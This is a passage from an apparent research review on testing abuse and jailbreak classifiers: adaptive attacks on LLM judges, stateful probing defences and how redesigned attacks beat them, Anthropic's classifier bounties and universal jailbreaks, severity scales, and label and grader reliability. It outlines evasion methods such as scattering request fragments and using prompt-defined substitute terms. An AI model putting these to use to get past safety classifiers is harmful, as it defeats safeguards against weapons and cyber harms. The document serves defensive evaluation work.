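An adaptive test needs a control in which the attacker resends the same text the same number of times, because a classifier can change its decision on identical input. Li and colleagues ran a small adaptive search on 50 requests that each judge had blocked but scored close to its threshold. With at most eight queries per request, the search got 11 past GPT-6 Astra and 5 past Jev. GPT-6 Astra had changed 7.5% of its decisions when it received identical cases again, and decisions near the threshold are probably the most likely to change, so some of the 11 might have passed if the same text had been resent.

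Li and colleagues repeated the search but showed the attacker only the decision, not the probabilities. The attacker succeeded on 14 requests against GPT-6 Astra and 4 against Jev. Hiding the probabilities made no clear difference to success, but it raised the median number of queries in a successful attack on Jev from four to six.

An attacker who learns only whether each query was blocked can still get past a classifier by making many queries. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attack of this kind, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. With up to 250,000 queries per request, it got 77% of 35 harmful requests past GPT-5.6 Luna acting as an LLM judge.

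| Test | Tries | What the attacker sees | Legitimate cases flagged | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues, seven leading models | 12 rounds per cluster | Verdict and reason | Not measured | 80.3% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 8 queries per request | Verdict and probabilities | 15% of look-alikes | 22% |
| Sabolić and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | Up to 250,000 queries per request | Verdict only | 0.35% of ordinary prompts | 77% |

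The last column cannot rank these classifiers, because nearly everything else differs too. Even the two false-positive rates come from different kinds of content.

The attacker's knowledge can range from the classifier's complete internal workings to only its public behaviour. Li and colleagues treat an attacker who knows the judge's questions as the realistic case for Jev, because its maker publishes a recommended list. Nasr and colleagues put no fixed limit on computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They argue that a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary processors is not secure. Operators also need to know what an attack costs to judge whether spammers will bother, so testers could report success at several budgets. A classifier that is fast and cheap to run is also fast and cheap to attack. Li and colleagues' whole search against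 Jev cost about $0.05 and took 200 seconds, compared with about 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra.

The false-positive rate matters because a classifier can resist attacks simply by being stricter. Strictness may partly explain Jev's resistance, and it may also be why GPT-5.5 did better than GLM 5.1 in the test by Jian and colleagues.

### Limiting tries and feedback

An operator can cap the number of submissions or suspend an account after several flags. Either measure should hinder attacks that need many thousands of queries, though none of these experiments measured the effect of a cap. A cap would do less against the method in EvoHarmBench, because twelve rounds on an average cluster of 22 posts take roughly 300 verdicts, which a spammer could spread over a few dozen accounts. An attacker can also practise on another model, where the operator's cap does not apply.

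Giving attackers less feedback has similar limits. Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs only the classifier's verdict. Jian and colleagues found that rewrites developed against one moderator worked about half the time against others, with no feedback from the new target. Feedback still helped, since the rewrites succeeded 72% to 77% of the time against the moderator they were developed on. Withholding the reason for a block would probably slow some attackers, but users who were wrongly flagged would not know what to change or how to appeal.

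### Detecting repeated probing

An attacker who repeatedly revises a text sends many similar messages. A classifier can detect this pattern only if it is stateful, meaning that it keeps a record of earlier messages instead of judging each message alone.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitoring system to catch cyberattacks divided among many accounts. Six people with full knowledge of how it worked and access to its scores spent two months attacking successive versions. They produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs, and the researchers used the weaknesses these exposed to improve the design. Unexpectedly, the system also helped to catch ordinary jailbreak attempts, because the attackers reused variants of the same text after switching accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related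 activity built up in other sessions, whereas a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens.

Sabolić and colleagues adapted this design to detect automated probing. Their version groups similar requests from all users. When a group reaches five requests, a second language model reads a sample and decides whether the group looks like an attack. If it does, the system blocks every later request that falls into the group. This cut the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 77% to 0%, and of PAIR, another automated attack, from 80% to 9%.

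But false positives rose tenfold, from 0.35% to 3.5% of ordinary prompts, because a harmless request can land in a blocked group. The company in the earlier example, with 10 million exchanges a day, would wrongly block about 350,000 a day instead of 35,000. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that a better prompt for the second model might reduce the false positives, but they did not test one.

They then redesigned both attacks with the defence in mind, and the success rate rose to between 97% and 100%. In one version they assumed the attacker knew the defence's exact settings. When the attacker had to guess how the defence measured similarity, the success rate was still at least 89%. They also found that an attacker could make the defence flag more ordinary users. With only 250 queries, 0.1% of all traffic, an attacker raised the false-positive rate by another 5.2 percentage points. These results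 apply to defences that group messages by similarity, and systems that link accounts in other ways may have different weaknesses.

### Retraining on new attacks

A classifier that is never updated misses more attacks over time, even when nobody is targeting it. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks on the first month of data. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

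Retraining largely solved this problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while a detector retrained every week missed 0.3%. People labelled only the first month. After that, the detector learned from its own verdicts and did as well as one that received correct labels every week. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector still labelled most new variants correctly. When people labelled only the first week, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% for one that received correct labels throughout.

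Piet and colleagues assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor design attacks to evade it. They warn that a detector retrained on its own verdicts fails when a completely new technique appears, because it labels the attacks as harmless and then trains on those labels. As a backup, they built a second system that takes the reusable part of a suspicious prompt and tests whether it makes a model answer other harmful requests. This system was less accurate overall but found some new kinds of jailbreak that the retrained detector missed.

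The evidence that retraining helps is much weaker when the attacker adapts. Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign, a language model trained on example attacks to resist prompt injection. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. They point out that researchers had the same problem with image classifiers. Training gave those classifiers meaningful protection only when researchers generated new attacks against the current model throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack they generated. The equivalent test for an abuse classifier would be to train it on the rewrites that beat it, run the whole loop again, and check after each cycle whether it flags more legitimate posts than before.

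## Human red teaming and bug bounties

Most of the adaptive tests so far used an attack program that revised its text in a fixed loop. Human attackers can also abandon an approach that isn't working, invent a new kind of disguise, or notice a fault in the software around the classifier. Companies therefore invite people to attack their classifiers, and some run bug bounties, which pay for each confirmed success.

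Anthropic has published detailed results from several such programmes for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a domain. They look for this kind of jailbreak because, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a novice who wanted to build such a weapon would need help with many steps and could not check the answers. A trick that works on one question, or only now and then, would be of limited use.

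### How a bounty works

For their bounty, Sharma and colleagues guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one that checked prompts and another that checked replies as the model generated them. They trained both on examples a language model produced from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, handled the reports.

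About 800 people applied. A language model scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had some jailbreaking experience. The researchers estimate that 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and gave them ten forbidden questions, chosen so that the questions themselves would not reveal dangerous information.

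To define success, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question, then turned its answers into a checklist of important details. A language model scored each submitted answer against the checklist, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. The payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report. For most of the programme, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and resubmit once.

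Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' hours from their queries, since nobody recorded the hours directly. They divided time into fixed-length intervals and counted a participant as working in any interval that contained at least one query. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. If participants overstated their hours in the survey, the estimate is too high.

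### Results from a prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports and excluded 28, mostly because they were invalid or off topic. When the researchers required only half the detail the unguarded model gave, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. When they required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

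The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately prioritised resistance to attack, so the red-teaming result shows that a very strict classifier can withstand months of attack, but gives little evidence about one that people could use.

Individual questions were also less secure than the headline result suggests. Participants got the model to answer every question at the half-detail standard, with four successful reports for the hardest question and more than 30 for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of these answers were of little practical use. Participants had often reworded the question so innocently that the reply lost its dangerous context, or drawn out very long replies that scored points through length. If so, they were beating the automated grader more than the classifiers.

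The researchers then replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% once they added the prompt classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even the model with no safety training gave few harmful answers, probably because participants had changed the questions so much. The drop from 14% to 0.5% is therefore a better guide to the classifiers' effect than the 0.5% alone.

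One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but the researchers found that the software had continued to send up to 128 tokens of a reply after the classifier flagged it. They treated this as a deployment fault and did not count it against the classifier, which is fair if the aim is to measure the classifier. A real attacker would still have received the text, and a test that submits examples directly to a classifier would not have found the fault.

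### A usable version and a public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues next built a version for chemical weapons only, with many more examples of permitted content and a smaller underlying model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. This version could be deployed, but no bounty participants had attacked it. They had thoroughly tested only the earlier version, which was too strict to deploy.

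In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of the method to the public for a week. The demonstration also concerned chemical weapons and had eight levels, each with one question. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another's jailbreaking method borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of the answer and change the method substantially for some questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

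Anthropic says the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

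Members of the public found a universal jailbreak in the demonstration, whereas invited participants had found none in the prototype after about as many hours. The questions and rules also differed, so refusal rates alone cannot explain the difference in results. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that a usable classifier would resist universal jailbreaks as well as the prototype did.

### What the newer designs were meant to fix

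Cunningham and colleagues began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by attacking the older pair of classifiers again. They found two families of attack, both of which worked because neither classifier saw the whole exchange. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text, so the prompt classifier never sees the request whole. In the other, the model replies in substitute terms that only the prompt explains, so the reply looks harmless to the reply classifier.

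The remedy was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then checks each new batch of the reply together with the prompt. Requests split into scattered pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to put the pieces together, and substitute terms are easier to decode when the classifier also sees the text that defines them. But the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read every reply.

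To reduce compute, the researchers arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first, about a third of the size of the second, reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. Only the second can block an exchange, so the first can be oversensitive without annoying users. The first passed on about 10% of traffic, so running both takes about 43% as much compute as running the larger one on everything (a third plus a tenth). The whole system, with newer models and other savings, used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. However, the second classifier never sees an attack that the first fails to flag.

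In the final system, a probe replaces the first classifier and adds almost no computation. Because it scores the reply as it is being written, a single odd token could trigger it and stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that it reacts to sustained signs of harm. They also stopped penalising it during training for rating the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmless.

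The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a raw score of 2, which on its own would mean an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives it −3. The combined score is −0.25, or a 44% probability. Depending on the threshold, a low classifier score can therefore prevent an exchange from being flagged despite a high probe score. The combination also beat the larger classifier alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, probably because the probe and the classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers it was compared with.

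### Counting serious vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues tested all four systems through bounties with eight questions each. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Because some systems received much more attention than others, they divided the number of vulnerabilities in each system by the number of queries participants sent to it.

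| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Flag rate on real traffic | Cost, older pair = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

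The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older pair, but the counts are small. If it were only as secure as the older pair, testers would still find two or fewer vulnerabilities in it about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the final system gives about 15%. The evidence of better security is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If security were equal, chance would produce a gap that large in their favour about one time in 22.

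These calculations wrongly treat queries as independent. One participant may send thousands of queries while developing a single attack, and another may use a program to send them. Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two systems. It raised the maximum payment from $25,000 to $35,000, gave participants practice questions with their checklists, and replaced four of the eight target questions. In the 2025 bounty, participants had no reason to improve an answer once it reached half detail, and Anthropic partly fixed this by paying extra for more detailed answers. These changes probably made the later bounties more productive, which counts in the newer systems' favour.

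Discovery times are even harder to interpret. Four attacks on the older pair obtained answers to all eight questions at half detail, and took a reported average of 27 hours to find. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues stress that 30 hours is the longest time to a first high-risk vulnerability in any of the systems. But there is only one such time for each system, and it is self-reported by the participant.

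The final system flags legitimate users less often than the older pair of classifiers did, but the improvement is easy to overstate. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. That earlier figure came from a small sample and a different set of rules. Their own version of the older pair flagged 0.073% of real traffic, and by that closer comparison the flag rate fell by about a third. The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the cascade did but used about an eighth of the compute.

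No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. In the cascade's bounty, too, no one had obtained answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Grading a finding by severity

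Counting vulnerabilities gives the same weight to a trick that exposes slightly too much chemistry as to one that could help an expert. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets a response to a request that the classifier blocks only as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

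In July 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed draft for cyberattacks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond tools they already have |
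| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | An attacker can obtain the technique more easily |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

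Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If someone did the same today, the model's output would be identical, but the gain would be zero and the rating CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

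The example shows that a jailbreak's severity depends on more than the classifier. Even if nobody fixes the jailbreak, it can become less severe when other companies release models that can do the same thing. It can also become more severe when someone publishes the technique, because discoverability scores zero while a trusted researcher keeps the technique confidential and gets the maximum score after publication.

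Because the scores are added, a public, broad and easy technique that gives attackers only slight help could get the same total as an obscure, narrow one that gives them expert help. Assessors could raise the rating of the technique that gives expert help, but under the rules they could not lower the rating of the one that gives slight help.

The assessment also leaves room for disagreement over what counts as a capability gain, and companies have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, played down a bypass of Claude Fable 5 reported in June 2026 on the grounds that weaker models could do the same. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, set their own timetables for fixing them, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several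 developers.

A shared scale could limit that discretion if outsiders helped to apply it. Anthropic developed its draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system that also considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The proposed system is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

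### Tests by governments

Two government bodies that evaluate AI models, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive*, the UK institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June 2026. None of them had found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

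The company retrained a classifier in response to the June bypass. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Government testers have no product to sell, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a company's own verdict. But these accounts come from Anthropic, and they omit most of the details needed to weigh the result, including how the hours were divided among the testers, how many queries each sent, what access they had, and how many forbidden tasks a technique had to unlock to count as universal. The bounty papers, despite their weaknesses, include most of these details. Anthropic has promised to give government testers earlier access to both its models and their safeguards, and to share new safeguards with them after a significant jailbreak.

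### What "no universal jailbreak found" supports

Participants in the final system's bounty found no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate is roughly one per 580 hours of effort. Four people working full time could put in that many hours in less than four weeks. The true rate may be far lower, but the bounty was too short to establish that. The bound assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a discovery and that future attackers resemble the participants.

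Experts with automated tools broke the cascade even though participants' 569,000 queries to it had produced a clean result, which gives reason to doubt that last assumption. A clean result over 198,000 queries to the final system therefore cannot rule out success by such experts. The bounty supports only the narrower conclusion that people with the skills of a typical participant are unlikely to find a universal jailbreak quickly.

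Pay affects who takes part and how long they persist. If finding a universal jailbreak really took 580 hours, the maximum payment of $35,000 would come to about $60 an hour, with a high risk of earning nothing. A skilled security consultant might reasonably decline. Someone who wanted the forbidden information would weigh the effort differently, and a government might too. The 2025 bounty also screened applicants for ethics, so it deliberately excluded some of the people the classifier is meant to stop.

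Other conditions favoured the participants, who knew how the system worked, could find out which of their answers had passed, and kept their accounts after repeated blocks. A real attacker might be banned after a few attempts and would not know whether an answer was correct. These advantages make a clean result more reassuring, though nobody has measured by how much.

Testers' failure to break a system is also stronger evidence of its security when they succeed against other systems using the same methods. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models under identical conditions and estimates what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but failed to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two successes show that the testers weren't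 simply incompetent, so their failures are evidence that the other two models have stronger safeguards.

A lack of reported jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model is secure if researchers have nowhere to report them. Gleave says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks.

An attacker who needs only one answer does not need a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, using attacks from public red-teaming competitions. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are thousands of times higher than the 0.0051 per 1,000 queries in Anthropic's bounty, but the two measure different things. Gray Swan counts each successful attempt, using attacks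 that people have already developed, while Anthropic counts techniques that work on most of a set of questions and includes in its query total all the failed queries that went into finding them. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give an attacker about even odds of succeeding at least once.

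## How reliable are the labels and the graders?

Every error rate for an abuse classifier depends on someone's decision about which cases are abusive. In a fixed test set, that decision is the label on each case. In an attack test, a grader decides afterwards whether the text that got past the classifier was harmful. When reasonable people would disagree, the error rate depends on who labelled or graded the cases.

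### How often people disagree

Percentages make agreement look better than it is, because most cases in many datasets are plainly harmless. Two people who each flag 10% of posts at random will agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore use measures such as kappa, which discount agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the same two people agreed on 90% of posts, kappa would be only 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, uses the same scale.

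Annotators' agreement depends heavily on their instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) split 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
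| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition was no better than asking for personal opinions, probably because people fell back on their own views. Detailed rules don't always produce agreement, though. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), experts judged whether posts were prosecutable as hate speech, and their average agreement was 0.42 under Italian law and 0.43 under UK law.

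Agreement between annotators also depends on which cases they label. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 1,275 prompts from a public safety dataset, selecting ones that were difficult for its own classifiers. The new labels matched the originals for 72% of prompts, and kappa between the new annotators was 0.55. By contrast, 17 people rated the harmfulness of AI outputs for *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) and reached an alpha of about 0.80.

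Some apparent disagreement between annotators is accidental. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators first gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of toxic comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their differences. After they corrected slips and set aside answers they accepted as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining differences to subjective interpretation.

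### What a majority label hides

Many datasets keep only the label that most annotators chose. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. A BERT classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 69% of test posts overall, but this average hides a gap between undisputed posts (80%) and disputed ones (58%).

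The 58% is less bad than it looks, because when two annotators outvote a third, individual annotators match the majority only two times in three. The classifier's confidence is more worrying, because it averaged 71% when the classifier chose wrongly on posts that annotators had split between hateful and offensive.

Annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, and those who disagreed over whether a text was hateful or offensive often highlighted much the same words. They seem to have set the boundary between the two labels differently, rather than read carelessly.

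Moderators disagree in practice as well. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, many of them political. About one in seven actions came from cases where moderators made conflicting decisions, and nearly half of these actions came from cases involving an automated moderator. Language models matched the final decision less often in disputed cases than in undisputed ones.

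### How much the annotator's background matters

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system, most of them deliberately borderline. People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Features of the request explained 27%. A tester who recruits a balanced panel will therefore remove some bias but should still expect plenty of disagreement.

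Annotators who belong to the group that a slur targets can also disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement was low, with an alpha between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur. The sample was small and recruited through AI research networks, and the posts came with little context. Even so, the result casts doubt on test sets that give every reclaimed slur a single correct label.

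### Wrong policy or wrong verdict

Suppose a classifier doesn't flag a post that calls landlords parasites. If its policy protects people based on occupation, the classifier has probably misapplied the policy, and retraining could fix that. If the policy covers only race, religion and sex, the classifier has applied it correctly. A tester who wanted the post flagged disagrees with the policy, and flagging it would require a new rule. If the policy mentions "vulnerable groups" without listing them, either verdict may be defensible.

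O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, tried to separate these cases at Reddit, where they work. They had a second model review 6,760 decisions on which a language model and human moderators had disagreed, checking whether the written rules could support the first model's decision. It found no support in 19.4% of the disagreements. In the rest, the moderators had enforced an unwritten norm or the rules allowed both outcomes.

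That 19.4% is probably a low estimate of the model's errors, because the second model checked whether a decision could be justified, not whether it was the best one. The human check covered only 30 cases, and the human ratings correlated with the second model's at 0.66. A community that wants its unwritten norms enforced would also count more of the decisions as errors.

O'Herlihy and Català then used a model to check 37,286 decisions from one community against three versions of that community's rules. Given only the rules' titles, the model rated the opposite decision as also defensible in 18.2% of cases. This fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full text, including examples and exceptions. Since a short definition had not helped the annotators of Twitter posts, a model's estimate of ambiguity may be a poor guide to how much people will disagree.

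One way to test whether a classifier follows its policy is to use only policies that people apply consistently. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, refined each policy until agreement between raters was at least 0.9. A classifier then can't do well just by guessing what most people find offensive. But Reddit keeps its rules general because very specific rules can create loopholes. A test built on precise policies would provide little evidence of how a classifier handles general ones.

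Developers can also relabel cases after seeing the results. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the guard model's developers reviewed 1,420 failures and judged that 77% of its apparent misses were harmless content that had been mislabelled, while 3% of its apparent false positives were mislabelled. They may be right about many of these cases, but they had an interest in the outcome. They also reviewed only failures, so they would not have found cases in which the guard agreed with a wrong label. A fair review would include a sample of the apparent successes.

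### Automated graders

An attack test can produce far more outputs than people can read, so testers usually have a language model grade them. They validate the grader by comparing its verdicts with those of people or another model, and the result depends on who checks. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people reviewed the same 76 outputs that a grader had called unsafe. They overturned 5, 7 and 15 of its verdicts, so the estimated share of wrong flags ranged from 7% to 20%.

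High overall agreement between graders can also hide disagreement about which outputs are unsafe. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a grader based on a DeepSeek model agreed on 90% of 400 outputs, mostly because both rated 325 of them safe. Of the 62 outputs that Llama Guard rated unsafe, the DeepSeek-based grader rated 26 safe.

### What "A Coin Flip for Safety" found

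*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a large human check of graders on outputs from attacked models. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods: repeating the plain request, two kinds of automatic optimisation, rewriting by another model, and best-of-N, which makes many random variations and keeps the most successful.

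People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid outside annotators to label the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the outside assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether an output was harmful.

The study compared these labels with the verdicts of four graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. It looked at three ways in which the graded material can differ from the material on which developers validated a grader:

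- attack shift, where an attack makes the output garbled or otherwise unusual
- model shift, where the output comes from a model with a different style
- data shift, where the kind of harm is harder to recognise, as with subtle propaganda compared with explicit violence

For the comparison across attacks and models, the researchers used 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders' average accuracy was barely better (57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another). Accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, but 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

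Changing JailJudge's threshold would not have helped much, because its area under the ROC curve on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks (random guessing gives 0.5). Combining graders did not solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label.

Before any human labelling, the researchers discarded every output that one grader, StrongREJECT, considered safe. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which the other four graders would probably have classified correctly, so these figures do not mean that graders guess at random on everything an attack produces. Because the discarded outputs were never labelled, the study also cannot show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed.

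Some of the errors may be differences in policy. Annotators counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not work, whereas a grader with a stricter definition of harm would label those responses harmless. The four graders are specialised models from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. The results are still good evidence that a grader's accuracy on ordinary outputs does not carry over to attacked ones.

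### When an attack beats the grader

Grader errors can make a failed attack look successful, especially when the attack is repeated. Suppose a model refuses every request, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its refusals as harmful. An attacker who tries once has a 1% chance of a recorded success. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one recorded success is 63%.

Best-of-N is especially exposed to this problem because it can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest attack success rate before correction for wrong flags and the lowest afterwards. An attack that uses the grader's score to choose its next attempt can also select for features the grader wrongly scores as harmful, such as length, which earned points in Anthropic's 2025 bounty.

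### Correcting the measured rate

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks, and the grader flags 90% of harmful outputs and 20% of harmless ones. How much these errors distort the measured success rate depends on how often the attacks really succeed.

| True success rate | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 27% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 55% |
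| 90% | 810 | 20 | 83% |

When few attacks succeed, most outputs are harmless, so the grader's wrong flags outnumber the harmful outputs it misses and the measured success rate is too high. With this grader, the two errors cancel at a true success rate of about 67%. Above that, the measured rate is too low because the grader misses more harmful outputs than it wrongly flags harmless ones.

To correct the estimate, people label a sample of the outputs, and the tester compares the grader's verdicts with theirs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same formula that operators can use to estimate how common abuse is:

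true rate = (measured rate − grader's false-positive rate) / (grader's detection rate − its false-positive rate)

In the first row, this gives (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction: it multiplies the measured rate by the grader's precision. Here precision is 90 out of 270, so the result is 9%. This result is slightly too low because the correction ignores the ten harmful outputs the grader missed.

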